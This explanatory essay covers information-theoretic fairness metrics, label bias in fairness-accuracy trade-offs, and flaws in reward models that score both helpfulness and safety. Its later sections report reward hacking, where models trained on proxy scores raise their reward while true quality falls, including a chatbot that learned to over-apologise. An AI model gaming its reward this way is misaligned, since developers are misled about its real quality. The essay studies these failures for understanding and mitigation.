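The Bank results also show an advantage of bits over percentages. With the gap limited to 1 point, a rival method was correct most often, at 88.1%. But none of its settings within that limit had an AUROC above 0.518, which is barely better than chance. It had probably learned to give nearly every client the same answer, which is usually right when few clients buy. Such a model would score close to zero in bits.

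### Two estimates from one table

The calculations so far treat the probabilities as known. In practice, an evaluator has a finite sample and puts the observed frequencies into the formulas, producing what statisticians call a plug-in estimate. Accuracy and separation then come from the same counts, so a chance fluctuation in the counts or an error in the recorded outcomes would change both.

In the two-group example, a model that is right 70% of the time about group B could easily be right about 65 or 75 of the 100 people sampled. With 65, the estimated accuracy is about 0.331 bits and the estimated fairness violation is about 0.202 bits. With 75, the estimates are 0.456 and 0.138. A lucky sample from the worse-off group therefore makes a model look both more accurate and fairer, while a lucky sample from the better-off group, if the model is less than perfect there, makes it look more accurate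 but less fair.

Plug-in estimates also have a systematic error. Even if predictions and groups are unrelated, they will almost never be exactly unrelated in a sample. Mutual information can't be negative, so these accidental patterns never cancel out, and the average estimate is too high. Xu gives the leading term of this bias for separation, and the same classical result covers accuracy. With K_U possible predictions, K_Y outcomes, K_Z groups and N people, the biases in nats are approximately

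accuracy: (K_U − 1)(K_Y − 1) / 2N

separation: K_Y(K_U − 1)(K_Z − 1) / 2N.

With two predictions, two outcomes and two groups, these biases are 1/2N and 1/N nats, where N is the number of people tested. If a model is right 70% of the time in both groups, its true separation violation is zero, but an estimate from 100 people will average about 0.014 bits. On the full Adult data, this bias is negligible.

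It is much larger in the occupation data, which come from the American Community Survey. With 20 occupations and 9 racial groups, the separation bias is more than eight times the accuracy bias. Xu used a small version of the data that left out records with missing values and a large version that kept them.

| People | Accuracy bias (nats) | Separation bias (nats) | People per cell of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
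| 2,576 | 0.070 | 0.590 | 0.7 |
| 575,989 | 0.0003 | 0.0026 | 160 |

The figures for the smaller dataset can't be used as corrections, because the formula assumes that every combination of prediction, outcome and group has a real chance of occurring and that the sample is large enough to show it. With 3,600 combinations and only 2,576 people, many combinations must be missing from the data, so the approximation fails. The plug-in estimate is badly unreliable at this size, and subtracting 0.590 would not correct it. Even for the larger dataset, the bias slightly exceeds 0.0025 nats, the strictest limit on violation that Xu set for the occupation task.

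Xu's own occupation results avoid much of this problem because they use soft counts. A model usually gives each occupation a probability, and a soft count adds up these probabilities instead of counting one guess per person. For a model that gave everyone a 5% chance of each occupation, Xu's estimate of the violation was zero to within rounding error. Drawing one occupation per person from those probabilities would have created accidental patterns and made the estimate positive. Soft counts still fluctuate when a model's probabilities vary from person to person, so some upward bias probably remains, but the formula for ordinary counts doesn't give its size.

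Whether a model seems fair can also depend on whether the counts are hard or soft. In a smile-detection task on celebrity photographs, several methods had a low separation violation after Xu converted their probabilities into yes-or-no answers, but the probabilities themselves still depended on gender.

The bias largely cancels only when an evaluator compares models on the same people with the same numbers of predictions and groups. Combining gender with race and family status, for example, raises the number of groups from two to eight, which multiplies the separation bias by seven and leaves the accuracy bias unchanged. An audit that uses more groups will therefore tend to show more unfairness in the same model.

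The bias can create a false trade-off. Two models for the occupation task, both tested on 50,000 people, could have the same true accuracy and the same true violation, but one uses all 20 labels and the other only 5. The bias inflates the measured separation violation by about 0.030 nats for the first model and 0.006 for the second. It inflates their measured accuracy by about 0.004 and 0.001 nats. The second model therefore looks fairer and less accurate, although neither difference is real. A fairness penalty that pushes a model towards fewer labels could produce this pattern during training, on top of any real loss of accuracy.

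### Estimators that err downward

Counting works only when predictions, outcomes and groups fall into a manageable number of categories. For continuous predictions such as insurance premiums, or for very detailed data, researchers often train a second model to estimate the information. In one approach, it guesses a person's group, Z, from the first model's prediction, U. Since I(U;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|U), better guesses indicate that the prediction contains more information about the group. If the second model guesses less well than the prediction allows, it underestimates that information and makes the first model look fairer than it is.

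*INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty with MINE, a popular neural estimator. MINE estimates mutual information by maximising a lower bound on it, which is awkward in fairness training, where the aim is to reduce mutual information. The developer has to retrain the estimator as the model changes, and a badly initialised estimator may give poor estimates throughout. A model could then satisfy the penalty while still depending on group in ways that a weak estimator fails to detect.

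Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, use approximations more safely. In their training objective, they replace the information to be reduced with an upper bound and the information to be preserved with a lower bound, so the value they minimise is never below the true value of the objective. They still used MINE to measure how much information about gender remained in their encoded version of the Adult data, and got between 0.01 and 0.08, against 0.29 to 0.63 for a competing method. They also trained another kind of model to guess gender from the encoded data. It was right 60% to 64% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common gender would have been right 67% of the time. Both checks suggest that little information about gender remained, though a stronger model might find some that both missed.

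*Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (Steinberg, Reid and colleagues, 2020) estimates violations of separation with two classifiers. The first uses the true outcome to predict the group, and the second also uses the regression model's prediction. The estimated violation is the average difference in how well they predict the group. This estimate is too low if the second classifier is weak and too high if the first is weak.

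The choice of estimator therefore affects how accuracy and fairness appear to relate. Plug-in counts tend to make a model look more accurate and less fair than it is, while lower bounds on both quantities tend to make it look less accurate and fairer. An evaluator who measures accuracy with plug-in counts and fairness violation with a lower bound is using separate instruments, but this combination tends to make the model look both more accurate and fairer than it is.

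### What a bit of violation means to the people affected

Zero violation has a clear meaning, and so does the maximum, where the true outcome and the prediction together reveal a person's group with certainty. Hertweck and Räz call it an open question what the values in between mean, if anything. They add that an improvement in these measures doesn't show that fairness has increased even slightly.

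A violation in bits doesn't indicate which group is worse off. In the two-group example, exchanging the groups leaves it at 0.169 bits. The same difference in error rates can also produce different violations. If the model's error rates are 45% and 55% for two equal-sized groups, the separation violation is 0.007 bits. If they are 5% and 15%, the gap is still ten percentage points, but the violation is 0.021 bits. Defending the larger figure on the grounds that members of the second group face three times the risk of an error would be a moral judgement, which can't be derived from the unit.

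The measured violation also depends on group size. Suppose group B makes up 1% of the population instead of half, and the model still makes errors for 30% of its members and nobody else. Each person gets the same treatment as before, but the violation falls from 0.169 bits to 0.021. Hertweck and Räz, following Steinberg and colleagues, normalise separation by dividing it by H(Z|Y), the uncertainty about a person's group once the outcome is known. On that scale the violation rises from 0.17 to 0.26, so normalising reverses which situation looks fairer.

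Different ways of adding up the same kind of unfairness can also rank models differently. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with a rival on the Adult dataset, using 20 groups and the independence criterion. At the strongest penalty compared, the MIFair model had lower mutual information than the rival (0.0045 against 0.0054). But it had a higher total (0.191 against 0.081) when the distances between each group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate were added up. Mutual information weights each group by its size, while the total counts every group equally, so a large gap for a small group matters much more in the total.

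Monnier and colleagues warn in a footnote that raw values for different fairness criteria are not, in general, comparable on a strictly common scale. Later in the paper, they compare such values directly and conclude that one model is less biased on one criterion than on another. Conventional measures supported that conclusion, but the warning still applies to the raw values. If bits of two kinds of unfairness aren't strictly comparable, sharing a unit isn't enough to establish how much accuracy a bit of unfairness is worth.

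A further difficulty with the coin toss from the frontier is that both measures depend on whether the developer keeps a record of each toss. When the developer tosses a fair coin to choose between the first two models, group A has a 15% chance of an error and group B a 30% chance. With the record, the separation violation is 0.085 bits and accuracy is 0.254 bits. If the developer destroys the record, the violation falls to 0.024 bits and accuracy to 0.231 bits, even though no prediction has changed and neither has anyone's risk of a wrong decision.

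## Can biased labels create a trade-off between fairness and accuracy?

Accuracy and separation both depend on the true outcome, but a developer usually has only a recorded one, such as a hiring decision, an arrest or an annotator's guess. The developer then uses these labels as the instrument for measuring both.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. A prejudiced assessor records 20 of the qualified people in group B as unqualified and labels everyone else correctly. One model predicts who is really qualified, and another copies the assessor's labels.

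| | Truthful model | Label-copying model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the labels | 90% | 100% |
| False-positive rate against the labels (A, B) | 0%, 29% | 0%, 0% |
| Accuracy against the truth | 100% | 90% |
| Qualified people rejected (A, B) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 40% |
| Applicants accepted (A, B) | 50%, 50% | 50%, 30% |

The assessor marked 70 people in group B as unqualified, and the truthful model accepts 20 of them, which gives the 29%. Measured against the labels, the truthful model has a separation violation of 0.088 bits and the copier has none. Measured against the truth, the truthful model has none and the copier has a violation of 0.118 bits.

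When separation is the fairness measure, the biased labels don't create a trade-off. They make the worse model look better on both fairness and accuracy. Because the two scores agree, a developer who checks both has little reason to doubt either.

The false trade-off appears when the developer measures fairness by acceptance rates, as the independence criterion does. Imagine a series of models that accept more and more of the 20 people the assessor wrongly rejected. Each extra acceptance narrows the gap in acceptance rates by one percentage point and lowers measured accuracy by half a point. Fairness seems to reduce accuracy, although each extra acceptance corrects a mistake. *How to be fair?* (2024) explains more generally that label bias doesn't change features or group membership, so a model's gap in acceptance rates is the same on biased and unbiased data, and only the accuracy score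 is wrong.

The company cannot detect this from its records, because it would hold exactly the same data if the assessor had been right and group B really had only 30 qualified people.

### Simulations with known label bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, avoided the problem by adding the bias themselves. They generated some datasets from scratch. They also took the COMPAS records, treated rearrest within two years as the truth, and randomly produced biased labels from it with a probability they controlled. In most tests, the true outcome was equally common in both groups, which for COMPAS meant leaving some people out of the test data. They compared an ordinary classifier with three that aimed for equal selection rates.

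When the bias probability was 0.25, the fairer classifiers on the COMPAS data had lower F1 scores against the biased labels but higher scores against the unbiased labels. Their advantage on the unbiased labels grew as the researchers added more bias.

Part of this result is built into the set-up. If two groups are equally qualified, a model that selects them at different rates must be wrong about somebody. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can seem circular, but note that a random classifier is also fair, so fairness alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. Fairness may not improve accuracy even when the trade-off between them is only apparent. In a simulation in *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a fair model did worse than an unfair one when the researchers scored both on a biased proxy, but about equally well when they used the true outcome.

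A more demanding test used COMPAS data in which the groups' rearrest rates did differ. Equal selection rates then reduced accuracy at first, even against the unbiased labels, and improved it only after the researchers had added a good deal of label bias. This seems the most useful result in the paper for anyone with real data, because it suggests that the answer depends on how large the bias is relative to any real difference between groups. (Rearrest is itself a doubtful truth, as Wick and colleagues note, since it misses crimes that police never detect.)

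They also skewed the training sample so that it contained too few positive cases from the protected group. Two of the fair methods equalised selection rates within that sample, so they overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. The third applied its fairness penalty to a large, representative set of people without labels, which was possible because checking selection rates does not require labels. Its selection rates stayed nearly equal.

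Collecting more records of the same kind is unlikely to fix biased labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative before training. This harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data did.

### When the labels are right but the features are not equally informative

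Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace the problem to the features rather than the labels. They assume that the recorded outcomes are true but that features such as exam scores are a noisier guide to ability in the unprivileged group. Their fairness measure is equal opportunity, the part of separation that requires a model to reject qualified people at the same rate in each group.

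Their argument starts with how well the features separate qualified from unqualified people within a group. Let P₀(x) be the probability of feature value x among the unqualified and P₁(x) its probability among the qualified. The Chernoff information is

C(P₀,P₁) = −min log Σ P₀(x)¹⁻ᵘ P₁(x)ᵘ,

where the sum runs over all values of x and the minimum over all u between 0 and 1. If the two distributions are identical, C is zero and the features are useless. The less they overlap, the larger C becomes. When qualified and unqualified people are equally common, the best classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates are each at most e⁻ᶜ. Dutta and colleagues reason with this bound because exact error rates are often hard to compute.

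In the paper's example, exam scores for qualified and unqualified people in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group, while qualified people average 4 in both. For distributions like these, C is the squared distance between the averages divided by eight, which gives 2 for the privileged group and 1.125 for the unprivileged group. The best cutoff is midway between the averages, at 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged group.

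| Group and cutoff | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, 2 (its best) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Unprivileged, 2.5 (its best) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Unprivileged, 2 (equal opportunity) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 90.9% |

With the best cutoff for each group, qualified people in the unprivileged group are almost three times as likely to be rejected as those in the privileged group. Lowering the unprivileged group's cutoff to 2 removes the difference but admits many more unqualified people. The developer could instead raise the privileged group's cutoff to 2.5, which would cut that group's accuracy to 96.3%. Dutta and colleagues prove that whenever C differs between the groups, the best classifiers are unfair by their measure, and any pair of cutoffs that makes them fair reduces accuracy in at least one group.

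The fair cutoff of 2 would be optimal for the unprivileged group if its unqualified members also averaged 0, and accuracy would then be 97.7%. On these "ideal" data, the same classifier is both fair and as accurate as possible. Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal distributions always exist.

They also consider a more practical remedy, collecting another feature. This increases C if and only if the new feature carries information about the outcome that the existing ones lack. In the example, they add a second test on which unqualified people in the unprivileged group average 1 and qualified people average 2. Though weak, the test raises the fair classifier's accuracy for that group from 90.9% to 92.7%.

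### Choosing what counts as unbiased

A proof that ideal distributions exist doesn't show that they describe real people. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal is generally not unique. They suggest choosing the one closest to the observed data, and they assume that outcomes in both groups are really as separable as they appear in the better-measured group. In the exam example, moving to the ideal data lowers the average score of unqualified people in the unprivileged group by one point and leaves all other scores unchanged. A developer would need an independent reason to think those scores were too high.

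In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) argue that researchers doing this kind of work contradict themselves when they accept that observed data are biased but treat the labels as true. This criticism is a little unfair to Dutta and colleagues, who consistently put the noise in the features rather than the labels, but their theorems don't cover cases like the prejudiced assessor. Cooper and Abrams also object to collecting extra data on disadvantaged groups, who often face more surveillance already. Dutta and colleagues reply that people apply for jobs or loans willingly, and that an institution can collect the extra feature for everyone.

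Labels can be accurate and still reflect bias. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes label bias from historical bias, where, for example, discrimination limits people's job prospects and they actually default on loans more often as a result. Correcting those labels means replacing what happened with what would have happened in a fairer society. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) does this explicitly, defining a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which attributes such as race have no causal effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. In that world, outcome rates are equal across groups, so independence, separation and sufficiency no longer conflict.

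They adjusted US mortgage records to approximate that world and found that fairer predictions were no longer less accurate. However, they had no better labels to check the adjusted records against, and removing group differences from data should make it easy to predict fairly. The result shows that the adjustment worked as designed. Whether lenders should be judged by the adjusted records is a question about values, and a lender that relies on them will still face the defaults that actually occur.

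Some trade-offs remain even with perfect labels. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, cite evidence that health costs predict medical need better for White patients than for Black patients, and that scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, predict later grades better for richer students. They measure unfairness by the difference between the groups' error rates. If the model can use group membership, the fairest and most accurate options all give the worse-off group its lowest possible error, so narrowing the gap further requires more mistakes about the other group. In the exam example, equalizing the error rates would mean raising the privileged group's error from 2.3% to 6.7%. If the model can't use group membership, closing the gap may require more errors in both groups.

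The two explanations call for different remedies, so it is important not to confuse them. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) develops a statistical test of whether an existing algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative, which could matter in a discrimination lawsuit. The test treats recorded outcomes as correct. In the job applicant example, it would therefore find no less discriminatory alternative to the label-copying model, because that model's predictions match the recorded outcomes for everyone in both groups.

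### Tests on real data with better labels

The closest thing to a direct test uses records of 856 school students. Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders asked people to guess from these records whether each student would pass an exam, after priming them in a way that produced bias against boys. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained models on the guesses with several fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against other guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual exam results. The methods with the best apparent trade-off on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual results.

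Adriaensen and colleagues used the same students to test a method that models the assessor as well as the applicant. Among the job applicants, the assessor rejected 20 of the 50 qualified people in group B, or 40%. If the model predicts a 50% chance that someone in that group is qualified, the chance of a positive label should be only 30% (0.5 × 0.6). Training compares this 30% with the labels, so the model can fit biased records while its prediction that the person is qualified stays at 50%.

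On the student data, this method had a higher F1 score against the exam results than the other fairness methods tested, although some of those looked better when measured against the biased guesses. It still did worse than a model trained on the exam results. Adriaensen and colleagues also simulated groups with a real difference in outcomes. Their method preserved that difference, whereas methods that force equal selection rates removed it along with the bias.

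The method needs the assessor's error rate as an input, because the labels alone don't determine it. The same labels fit equally well if a person has a 50% chance of being qualified and the assessor rejects 40% of qualified people, or if the person has a 30% chance and the assessor is unbiased. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore estimate the rate from a small sample that has both kinds of label. Their simulations suggest that modest mistakes in the estimate do little harm.

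The evidence from the student data is encouraging but limited. Both studies use the same small dataset, its bias was partly engineered, and Defrance and colleagues expect that some bias remains in the exam results too. They call for more datasets with two sets of labels, which are rare. Adriaensen and colleagues found another, a collection of celebrity photographs in which other researchers had cleaned the labels for whether a person's mouth was slightly open. Training on the cleaned labels improved the F1 score by about 10%. Errors in the original labels were related to smiling, blurred images and high cheekbones, and correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for any one.

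In medicine, researchers can sometimes replace a poor label with a better one. One widely used algorithm treated health spending as a stand-in for illness and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), correcting the stand-in substantially increased the share of Black patients the algorithm selected for extra care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) compared Black and White patients whom a model had classed as high-risk, using a measure of how readily a model learns from each group's data. The groups differed by 0.47 on this measure when the model predicted total costs, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it predicted active chronic conditions. Among low-risk patients, the groups still differed whichever outcome the model predicted.

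*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) describes a model for hospital patients that missed many events among neurological patients, probably because the label defined an event using a blood-pressure threshold that was too low for them. Recalibrating the scores and training separate models did not help, so the researchers changed the label, raising the threshold for this group by 10 mmHg. The share of the group's events that the model detected rose from 48% to 63%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 35 percentage points to 19, with a small loss for respiratory patients. But the new threshold also changed which events counted, so the improvement reflects both a better model and a different test.

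## What goes wrong when one reward model scores both helpfulness and safety?

Nobody records a true outcome for a chatbot's answer that could expose a biased score, so developers train reward models on people's preferences. When one reward model scores both helpfulness and safety, any error it learns from those preferences affects both results. Training a chatbot on the scores tends to make the error larger.

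### How one number absorbs two criteria

Suppose annotators preferred response w to response l as an answer to prompt x. If R is the reward model's score, the Bradley–Terry loss for that comparison is

loss = −ln σ(R(x,w) − R(x,l)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

As before, σ(d) is the chance that people prefer a response with a lead of d points. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it trails by two points. Each training step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(d). A pair the model gets wrong by two points therefore changes it about seven times as much as a pair it gets right by two points.

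When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest where σ(d) equals the share of them who chose the leading response. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a complete, well-organised answer. The refusal is safer and the answer is more helpful. If half the annotators choose each, training pushes the two scores towards equality. It would do the same for two nearly identical answers that annotators had picked between at random. A gap of zero can therefore mean that the responses hardly differ, or that one is much safer and the other much more helpful. No later adjustment to the score can separate these cases, because the training data contain only a winner and a loser.

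People find it harder to judge helpfulness and safety together, too. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when Dai and colleagues asked them for a single overall preference. When asked about each criterion separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In spot checks of a tenth of the data, the researchers approved at least 90% of the labels from the separate questions, but fewer than 80% of those from the single question.

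### One score with two cutoffs

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) uses an extreme form of the merged score. It is a small study of a small, old model, included here only because its scoring makes the problem easy to see.

Pant started with Meta's language model OPT-350M and trained three more versions of it, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and one with SFT followed by DPO. SFT teaches a model to imitate responses that annotators preferred, while DPO teaches it to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. A public reward model then gave each response a single score, usually between −10 and +3. Responses to 50 prompts containing "kill", "murder" or "rape" counted as harmful if they scored below −3, and responses to 50 ordinary prompts counted as helpful if they scored above −2.

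| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

The two cutoffs divide the reward model's scores into three ranges. Below −3 a response is harmful and unhelpful, from −3 to −2 it is harmless but unhelpful, and above −2 it is harmless and helpful. No score represents a response that is helpful but harmful, which is the most important case for a safety test to catch. The model would have to score clear, accurate instructions for a murder as either harmless or unhelpful.

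Pant applied each cutoff to its own set of prompts, so no response received both labels. The two rates still depend on the same scale, so anything that raises scores on both sets, such as more fluent writing, will tend to raise both rates. Pant also reports that the base model sometimes gave empty or irrelevant answers, which scored very low. An empty answer to a request for help with a murder is harmless, but it counts as harmful if it scores below −3.

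The harmlessness rates differ by at most 12 percentage points, or six of the 50 prompts, which is too little to rank the models. With 50 prompts, a rate near 45% has a standard error of about 7 points, so its 95% interval extends roughly 14 points either way. The abstract ranks the SFT-then-DPO model first on every metric, but SFT alone did better on harmlessness. The average scores on the harmful prompts give a different order, with the SFT-then-DPO model lowest at −3.68, against −3.60 for the base model. The increase in helpfulness from 22% to 66% is much too large to be due to chance.

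It is less clear whether that increase reflects helpfulness, because the whole study relies on one dataset. The three trained models learned from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences that Anthropic released. Pant took the test prompts from its test portion, and the reward model's training data also included HH-RLHF. If the annotators preferred a certain tone regardless of content, the chatbots learned to write in that tone and the reward model learned to score it highly. The labels were also noisy, and Pant easily found pairs in which the chosen response was as harmful as the rejected one. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from the chatbots and the reward model learning the same quirks of the dataset.

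### Giving each criterion its own model

Developers recognized early that using a single score causes problems. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Dai and colleagues objected that developers then have to weight the two scores by hand.

In their own method, Safe RLHF, annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings trained a "cost model", whose loss has an additional term that pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Zero, which has no special meaning in an ordinary reward model, is therefore the boundary between safe and unsafe. Training rewards the chatbot for helpfulness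 and penalizes it for cost, and the penalty's weight rises when the average cost is too high and falls when it is acceptable.

After three rounds, crowdworkers marked 2.45% of the chatbot's responses as harmful, down from 53.08% at the start. Human evaluators also found it more helpful, so the evidence of improvement doesn't come only from the reward and cost models' scores. A comparison run with one overall preference per pair of responses also improved helpfulness, but improved harmlessness much less.

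*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a more thorough separation:

- **Helpfulness:** DeepSeek trained this reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the lengths of winning and losing responses across the dataset. The score covers only the final answer.
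- **Safety:** This reward model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe, with no pairs at all. The score covers the model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

In training, each general query belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and the response received only the matching score. A single error therefore could not benefit a response on both objectives. But a needless refusal in the safety set also carried no helpfulness penalty, at least within that stage of training.

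### Can one reward model be good at both?

A single reward model that judges both helpfulness and harmlessness well may be hard to find. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 reward models, including general LLMs prompted to act as judges, on more than 18,000 pairs of responses. Among the ten strongest, models that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, with a rank correlation of −0.57. For instance, Eurus-RM-7B picked the better response in 81.8% of helpfulness pairs and 69.3% of harmlessness pairs, while Starling-RM-34B did so in 77.4% and 79.5%.

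Across all 19 reward models, accuracy on helpfulness and accuracy on harmlessness rise together, with a correlation of about +0.77. Among the ten strongest models overall, the correlation is −0.57, which Zhou and colleagues read as a trade-off. Helpfulness favours detailed answers and harmlessness favours refusals, so a reward model that has learned only the surface style of one will do badly on the other. That is plausible, but the negative correlation is weak evidence for it. With ten models, it could be chance. Choosing the strongest models overall can also create a negative correlation by itself, because a model that is poor on one criterion gets into the top ten only if it is very good on the other.

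That positive correlation also calls for some caution. GPT-4 supplied the reference verdicts for both criteria, so a model could do well on both tests partly by favoring the same kinds of answers as GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 75.4% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. The criteria also overlap by design. If two responses were equally harmless, the one that offered more guidance scored higher for harmlessness, and the prompt for LLM judges on the harmlessness test included an instruction to consider helpfulness too.

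### When alarming words lower the score

A separate safety model can still learn to penalise the wrong things. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model penalised harmless text for containing alarming words. One response told a novelist that a character couldn't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. The cost model gave it 0.80, well into the unsafe range. Another response refused to help someone obtain sensitive information from government databases, calling social engineering "dangerous and unethical", and got 0.70. These are selected examples from researchers promoting a rival cost model, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

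Pandit and colleagues blame the pairwise rankings. When both responses in a pair are safe, the ranking term still pushes the score of the slightly less safe one up, towards the unsafe side. Five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of responses. This looks like a real but avoidable risk. A model that can assign any score could lower the scores of all the safe responses by the same amount, which would keep their order and classify them better. A limited model, or one whose training stops early, may not learn to do this.

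Words for groups of people can have the same effect. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used two reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Both models ranked words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", near the bottom, and one ranked them alongside slurs and words for violence. This is probably because such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected examples that reward models learn from.

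A reward model that scores both helpfulness and safety could rate an answer about gay history as both less safe and less helpful than an equally good answer about gardening. If a developer uses separate models, a false alarm about safety lowers only the safety score.

### Why training on the score makes the error worse

Training favours responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The worked example with the judge that favours polished prose shows how much overrating matters. Suppose the true qualities and errors there all follow normal distributions, and a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest total.

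On average, the winner's safety score will be 1.74 points higher than a typical response's. Of this, 0.63 comes from true safety, 0.89 from the error the two scores share, and 0.22 from the safety score's own error. The capability score rises by the same amount, with the same breakdown. A developer who uses the same two scores to measure progress will report a gain of 1.74 points on each objective, while an independent evaluator would find 0.63.

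Choosing from more candidate responses inflates the scores further. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, if scoring errors don't have unusually heavy tails, the highest score among K responses overstates that response's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, plus any error common to all the responses. The variable v measures how widely the errors vary between responses. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises the square-root term by about 41%.

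In this simple case true quality still improves, but by less than the scores suggest. Training can lower quality because it changes the model that writes the responses. The model may start producing text unlike the reward model's training data, and the reward model's errors can be much larger on such text. Quality can then fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton first measured it systematically in 2022.

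A recent example is *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trained models against rubrics (lists of criteria that a grader checks) rather than a Bradley–Terry reward model. In one run, the researchers trained a model on medical questions and tested it on a different set, HealthBench-Hard, using both a proxy score like the one used in training and an independent "gold" score. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%. By step 600 the gap between them had grown from 29 points to 44. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Both runs measured answer quality, so they don't show how a safety score would behave under the same pressure.

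DeepSeek saw something similar with its helpfulness reward model. The reward rose during training while the chatbot's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The developers therefore used rewards from preference-trained models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. For maths and code, they checked answers with rules instead of using such models. The report includes no comparable test of the safety reward model.

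*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The chatbot in training apologised more and more until training collapsed. If a single reward model with this flaw had scored both safety and helpfulness, the extra apologies would have looked like progress on both.

According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers typically watch two measures during training: the reward and how far the model has moved from its starting point. Both can look healthy while quality declines, and only a separate evaluation reveals the problem, which developers often skip or run only at the end. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each further round helps less.

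### What separate models can still share

Two reward models with different names can still make the same mistakes, partly because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which already has biases.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used many phrasings of a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and recorded how each model scored every possible answer. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "ability", while Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

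To isolate the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The difference between them was largest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Training on more data reduced the gap, and with about 100,000 comparisons it had mostly gone. But models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both with that much data. Another developer's pair of Llama and Gemma models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the training method deliberately preserved features of the original language model.

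If a developer builds a helpfulness model and a safety model from the same base, both could inherit the same leaning, and separate preference data might not remove it. The evidence is indirect because Christian and colleagues compared models built from different bases, not helpfulness and safety models built from the same one, and mostly studied one-word answers. A preference for "freedom" over "love" is an error only if it changes scores for reasons unrelated to how helpful or safe a response is.

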